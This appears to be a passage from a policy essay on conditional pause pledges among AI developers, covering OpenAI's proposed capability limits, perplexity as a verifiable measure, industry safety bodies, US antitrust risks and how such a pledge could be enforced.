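OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They want developers to agree on those limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This resembles the sample pledge, but with a series of thresholds that the whole industry shares. It is also a more practical competitor clause than the one in OpenAI's Charter, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safer rival that was close to building AGI first.

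A shared limit needs a measure that rivals can check. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a week earlier that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate its perplexity, so the measure is close to verifiable in Hart's terms.

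But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, and a limit on it would be easy to game. Developers could rely more on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could build the dangerous ability while staying within the limit.

This is a strong objection to perplexity as the only measure. It is weaker against agreed limits in general, since developers could combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities and a cap on computing power. But each added measure gives them something else to dispute, and they would need someone to settle those disputes.

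The companies have reportedly discussed an industry-run safety body, which might do this. The American nuclear industry offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives. Each company had reason to support it because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. A government regulator that could close plants also backed the institute. An AI body without such a regulator could expel a developer that broke the rules, but the developer might gain more from an early release than it lost by being expelled. Anthropic has said that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice.

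### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or cutting output, without considering their benefits. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A pact to delay the best models could fall into either group, because it would keep customers from getting models they would have had under competition.

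An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price for a project, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could not justify their rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers who defended an agreement to pause on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

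The reason for such suspicion is that companies agreeing to go slowly may be protecting the public or just saving themselves money, and a judge may have trouble telling which. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt.

A developer can lawfully pause alone, even if it hopes that others will follow. Publicly offering to pause if a named rival also pauses carries more antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a call how the company would end a price war if its only major rival cooperated. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A clause about safety standards is much easier to defend than one about prices, but a lawyer would still prefer "we will match the strongest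 safeguards in the industry" to "we will delay if you do".

Government involvement can protect companies from antitrust liability, but how much depends on its form. If Congress required a pause, companies would be obeying the law, and they can lawfully lobby for such a law together. Informal encouragement gives much less protection. In 1940, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved. The Defense Production Act offers a defence to companies that make voluntary agreements under its procedures, which the government used during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. But Congress wrote that law mainly to help companies produce more, so an agreement to hold back products would fit it awkwardly.

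The FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so the agency is unlikely to challenge an agreement that the task force supports. But the FTC can't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who may recover three times their losses. The accord carries little of this risk because it delays no products, and common testing standards would probably be safe too if each company decided for itself what to release. OpenAI's limits would be harder to defend because developers would be agreeing not to sell better models until they met certain conditions.

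### Realism or excuse

Defenders of competitor clauses can say that the clauses describe what developers would do anyway. An unconditional promise to pause misleads the public if the company will drop it under pressure. A conditional promise tells people what has to change before they can count on a pause, and it may also reward rivals for becoming more careful, as in the simulation.

Critics can reply that a developer that looks for a careless competitor will nearly always find one. The answer depends on what a commitment requires when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic's 2024 policy required the company to keep its safeguards unless it found that a rival had gone ahead without them. Under Appendix A, it has no duty to delay unless it finds that its rivals are far behind or careful. If Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, it may now go ahead, whereas before it had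 to keep its safeguards. Such uncertainty is normal, so this change matters more than the wording of any of the three scenarios.

Anthropic is honest about its intentions in these clauses, and its recent pause shows that it doesn't see them as the most it should do. But the clauses are weak promises because the company judges its rivals in private and acts on its own conclusion. A better clause would name the competitors, have an outsider decide whether its condition had been met, and keep the safeguards in force until the outsider found that it had.

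### The four tests

Suppose the main developers all sign the sample pledge and add:

> "A signatory may suspend this pledge only after the joint assessor certifies that another developer has released a model above T without confirmation."

The signatories could change this pledge only if they all agreed. They might all agree if it became expensive, so an outside body should also have to consent. Developers that never signed are another problem, because a release by any one of them would allow every signatory to suspend the pledge.

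Rivals are better than the public at detecting a breach. They can test each other's products, they hire each other's staff, and they have a commercial reason to complain. But they can't see models that another company uses only internally, so the assessor would need access to those models at every company.

Signatories could sue each other under the contract, but American courts won't enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law. A developer that wanted to escape could argue that the whole pledge was illegal from the start. Government approval under a statute would therefore make the pledge enforceable as well as safe to sign.

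A developer that broke its pledge would mainly lose the others' restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gains 2 once by releasing while its rival pauses, then loses 4 in every later year if both stop pausing. By the formula for relational contracts, the pledge holds as long as the developer values next year's payoffs at least a third as much as this year's. A company that expects to compete for decades would easily meet this condition, but one that expects its next release to settle the race would not.
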